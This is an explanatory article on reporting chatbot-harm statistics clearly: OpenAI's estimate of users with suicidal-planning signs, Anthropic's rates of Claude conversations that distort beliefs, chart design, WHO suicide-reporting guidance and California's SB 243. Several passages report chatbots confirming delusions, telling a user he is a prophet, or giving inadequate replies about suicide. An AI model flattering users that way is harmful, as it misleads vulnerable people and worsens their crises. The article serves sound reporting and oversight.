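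Telling readers that evidence is weak can reduce their trust in it. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, showed Americans a graphic about eye protection against COVID-19. People who read that the evidence was of low quality trusted it slightly less than people who read nothing about its quality. That may be appropriate, since people should put less trust in weak evidence. A company might not want to lower readers' trust in its own estimate, but a journalist reporting that estimate has no reason to avoid doing so.

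Advice to disclose more also conflicts with advice to keep the text short. The FDA chapter on numbers recommends cutting any information that isn't critical. In studies of hospital quality reports, people understood more and made better choices when they had less to read, especially if they were weak with numbers. A writer can follow both pieces of advice by putting the rate and its most important limitation first and leaving technical details to a later paragraph.

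### A checklist

This checklist combines the guides' advice with problems specific to AI usage studies.

1. Use one denominator throughout, large enough to give whole numbers.
2. Put the rate and the absolute number together.
3. State the unit and the period, such as users in a week.
4. Keep signs of distress apart from harm, and harm apart from harm the chatbot caused.
5. Give the starting level beside any reduction.
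6. Give the classifier's error rate, or mention that the company hasn't published it.
7. Point out any group or topic in which the problem is concentrated.
8. Name the most important thing that nobody knows.

The patient guides don't cover classifier error, because the risks they deal with usually come from trials and medical records. They also have little need to separate signs from harm, since the events they count, such as heart attacks, are themselves the harm. For suicide, the gap between signs and harm is wide even when experts make the assessment. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) quotes an estimate by Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, that three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. His estimate can't be applied to the 1.2 million ChatGPT users, because a classifier's flag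 is not a clinician's judgement. But it shows that reading "signs of planning" as "about to die" would be a serious mistake.

A headline has room for only the first four items. A short news story has room for all eight.

### OpenAI's estimate, rewritten

Here is a version of OpenAI's 0.15% estimate that follows the checklist:

> OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, about 15 of every 10,000 ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is roughly 1.2 million users. Software flagged the conversations, and OpenAI has not published the software's error rate. The company gave no separate figure for teenagers. The estimate does not show how many of these users came to harm, or whether ChatGPT helped them or made things worse.

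A denominator of 1,000 would be easier to picture than 10,000, but it would give 1.5 users. A denominator of 10,000 gives 15, and it also makes OpenAI's estimate for possible psychosis or mania a whole number, 7.

The revised wording omits "extremely rare" because Fagerlin and Peters advise using such labels with care, and readers who have both the rate and the count don't need a label to interpret them.

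The passage attributes the rate to OpenAI but not the 1.2 million, which also depends on a separate user total. It keeps "signs" and "possible", although cutting them would make the sentence more striking. The last sentence addresses the most likely misreading, that ChatGPT made 1.2 million people suicidal, in line with the fifth of Blastland and colleagues' rules.

A story that mentions OpenAI's improvements needs two more sentences:

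OpenAI also estimates that its models now give 65% fewer inadequate replies about suicide and self-harm. It has not published how common such replies were in ordinary use before the reduction.

"Inadequate replies are now 65% less common" is better still, because OpenAI reported a lower *rate*, and "65% fewer" could mean fewer inadequate replies in total. If the company published the starting level, the second sentence could give the absolute improvement, such as "from 20 to 7 of every 1,000 replies".

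### Anthropic's estimates, rewritten

Anthropic gave each of its severe rates a different denominator, from 1 in 1,300 conversations to 1 in 6,000. A clearer version would be:

> Anthropic used software to examine about 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. About 8 of every 10,000 (about 1,100 in total) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. About 5 of every 10,000 (about 700) had severe potential to distort the user's value judgements, and about 2 of every 10,000 (about 250) had severe potential to distort the user's actions. Lesser problems were more common, especially in conversations about relationships. One person checked the software's grades on 50 conversations, too few to show how often it wrongly finds a severe case. The study did not measure how many people were affected or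 harmed.

The counts come from the sample because Anthropic hasn't published how many conversations Claude has in a week. A projection for all of Claude's users would be more striking, but it would require guessing that number.

One in 6,000 is about 1.7 in 10,000, so rounding it to "about 2 in 10,000" raises the rate by a fifth. A denominator of 100,000 would give the more exact figures of 76, 48 and 17. Rounding is justified for a general reader because small numbers are easier to remember, but a researcher comparing this year's rate with next year's should use the exact figures.

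The sentence about relationships leaves out the 8% to 10% rate for that topic because that rate includes moderate cases and would look far too high beside "8 of every 10,000". A longer article could include it with an average that also includes moderate cases.

### Why the two sets can't be ranked

Using a common denominator can mislead readers in a new way. Anthropic's 8, 5 and 2 add up to 15, which is also OpenAI's number for suicidal planning. The match is a coincidence, but a reader could easily take it to mean that ChatGPT and Claude are equally dangerous.

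More importantly, the companies counted different events. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she plans to kill herself, and it persuades her to call her sister. OpenAI's 15 would include her whatever the chatbot replied, but the conversation might not count in any of Anthropic's three groups. If a chatbot instead assures a man that he is a prophet, that conversation counts toward Anthropic's 8, but OpenAI's 15 would not include him unless he also showed signs of suicidal planning.

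The units, the classifiers and the mix of users differ too. A fair ranking would require applying the same definitions and the same tested classifier to both companies' logs, counting the same unit, and comparing similar users discussing similar topics. Until that happens, an article that covers both studies should keep them in separate paragraphs and tell readers why.

### A chart of 10,000 dots

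The FDA chapter recommends icon arrays, which it calls pictographs. For OpenAI's estimate, a designer could draw a 100-by-100 grid of grey dots and colour 15 of them dark orange. Each dot would stand for 80,000 weekly users, so the caption could give both the rate and the count: "15 of 10,000 dots, or about 1.2 million of 800 million users".

The orange dots should be next to each other at the start of the top row, where readers can count them. Scattering them would show more realistically that affected users are spread among everyone else, but readers would have to hunt for them. On a phone screen 7 centimetres wide, each dot would have less than a millimetre of space, so the chart also needs an enlarged view of that corner and a label with the number.

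The chart's 15 solid dots look like confirmed cases, but some may be false alarms, and other cases may be hidden among the grey dots. The designer could draw the 15 as outlines and explain why in the caption, but can't show how many are wrong because OpenAI hasn't published that number.

Anthropic's estimates need three separate squares, with 8, 5 and 2 coloured symbols. A single square with 15 would wrongly suggest that no conversation had more than one problem. Speech bubbles would be better than dots because they would remind readers that each symbol represents a conversation, not a person.

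A headline can give the essentials in one sentence, such as "About 15 in 10,000 weekly ChatGPT users, or 1.2 million, show signs of possible suicidal planning, OpenAI data suggest". A headline for the Claude study could be "About 8 in 10,000 Claude chats could seriously distort users' beliefs, Anthropic study suggests".

Before publishing, a company or newsroom should test its wording on a few people. Fagerlin and Peters point out that this can cost nothing, because colleagues from outside the field, such as cafeteria staff, can read a draft. Asking these readers three questions would catch most problems: how many of every 10,000 users are affected, what the software found in those users' chats, and whether ChatGPT caused it. If several readers answer "yes" to the last question, the draft needs a sentence explaining that the figures don't show causation.

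### Special care in reporting on suicide

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes guidance for journalists on reporting suicide, because prominent and detailed coverage of a suicide can lead to more deaths. Stories about people who got through a crisis may have the opposite effect. WHO asks journalists not to describe methods, sensationalise suicide, make it seem normal or reduce it to a single cause. It also asks them to tell readers where to get help.

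Lawsuits against chatbot companies sometimes quote conversations about suicide methods, and a reporter can describe how the chatbot failed without repeating the methods. "ChatGPT drove him to suicide" gives a single cause for a death that probably had several, and states an allegation as fact.

A large count by itself might also make suicidal planning seem more normal than it is. Nobody appears to have tested this with the AI figures, but giving the rate next to the count is an easy precaution. It also helps to follow the FDA chapter's advice to present both sides of a risk, by saying that the software detected explicit signs of suicidal planning in 15 of every 10,000 weekly users and none in the other 9,985.

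Earlier editions of the WHO guidance advised leaving the word "suicide" out of headlines about a death. That is harder in a story about a statistic, because a vaguer phrase such as "in crisis" would change what the number means. Using the word without naming a method or adding a dramatic adjective seems a reasonable compromise.

Some readers of these stories will be among the people they describe, so an American story can include 988, the national crisis line, and a British one can include the Samaritans' number, 116 123. Reporters should also avoid shaming people for confiding in a chatbot, since some of them have told nobody else.

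### What California will require from 2027

So far, companies have chosen whether to publish anything. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, will require companies that run companion chatbots to report a number every year. The law defines these chatbots as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a service such as a crisis line. From 1 July 2027, operators must also report how many of these referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year, along with their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will post the data online.

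The law limits the report to "only" the listed items, which don't include a denominator such as the number of users. Suppose one chatbot has 100 million users and issues 500,000 notices in a year, while another has a million users and issues 20,000. The first would look 25 times worse in the state's data, even though it issued 50 notices per 10,000 users and the second issued 200.

The number of notices also differs from the number of people. At ChatGPT's size in October 2025, one notice per week for each user with explicit signs of suicidal planning would come to about 62 million a year, while one for every message with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts would come to about 475 million. A company could move between these totals by changing its settings, even if its users' distress stayed the same.

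A high count of helpline notices could mean that many users are suicidal, that the chatbot detects distress well, or that it shows the notice to anyone writing sad fiction. A low count could mean that few users are suicidal or that the chatbot misses most of those who are. If the public condemns operators for high counts, operators will have a reason to issue fewer notices, contrary to the law's purpose.

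According to an analysis from the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. Independent auditors would also have checked that operators complied. In a later legislative analysis, the count of referrals had replaced both figures. Referrals are easier to count than suicidal thoughts, but the change removed the only number directly about the chatbot's behaviour. The final law still requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it doesn't require them to report the result.

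The law applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot to a user in California, but its reporting clause doesn't specify whether to count only notices shown to Californians. If one company reports its worldwide total and another reports only its California total, the two numbers won't be comparable.

It is also unclear which chatbots are included. The later analysis of the bill contrasts companion apps such as Replika with "general-use models such as ChatGPT". But in July 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took the view in its *SB 300* (2026) analysis that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots too. If OpenAI and Google disagree, the state's list could leave out the most widely used products.

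SB 300, the bill in that analysis, would tighten the rules on sexual content for minors and leave the reporting duty unchanged. MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reported that in September 2026 California's governor signed 13 other bills on children's online safety, including limits on teenagers' use of chatbots. Anyone interpreting the first reports should check the reporting clause as it stands in July 2027.

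The counts will still have some uses. If the operator of a popular companion chatbot reported no referrals, that would deserve an investigation. If an operator's procedures and number of users stayed the same, a sharp change in the count from one year to the next would be worth explaining. The descriptions of procedures may be more informative than the counts, because they could show what triggers a notice and how often one user can receive it.

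Lawmakers could make the numbers more useful by adding three items: how many people in California used the chatbot that year, how many different users received a notice, and what share of notices in a random sample human reviewers considered justified. Saltz and Leibowicz note that the industry hasn't agreed on how to report such measurements while protecting users' privacy. But these totals wouldn't identify anyone on a large service, and a very small one could report ranges instead.
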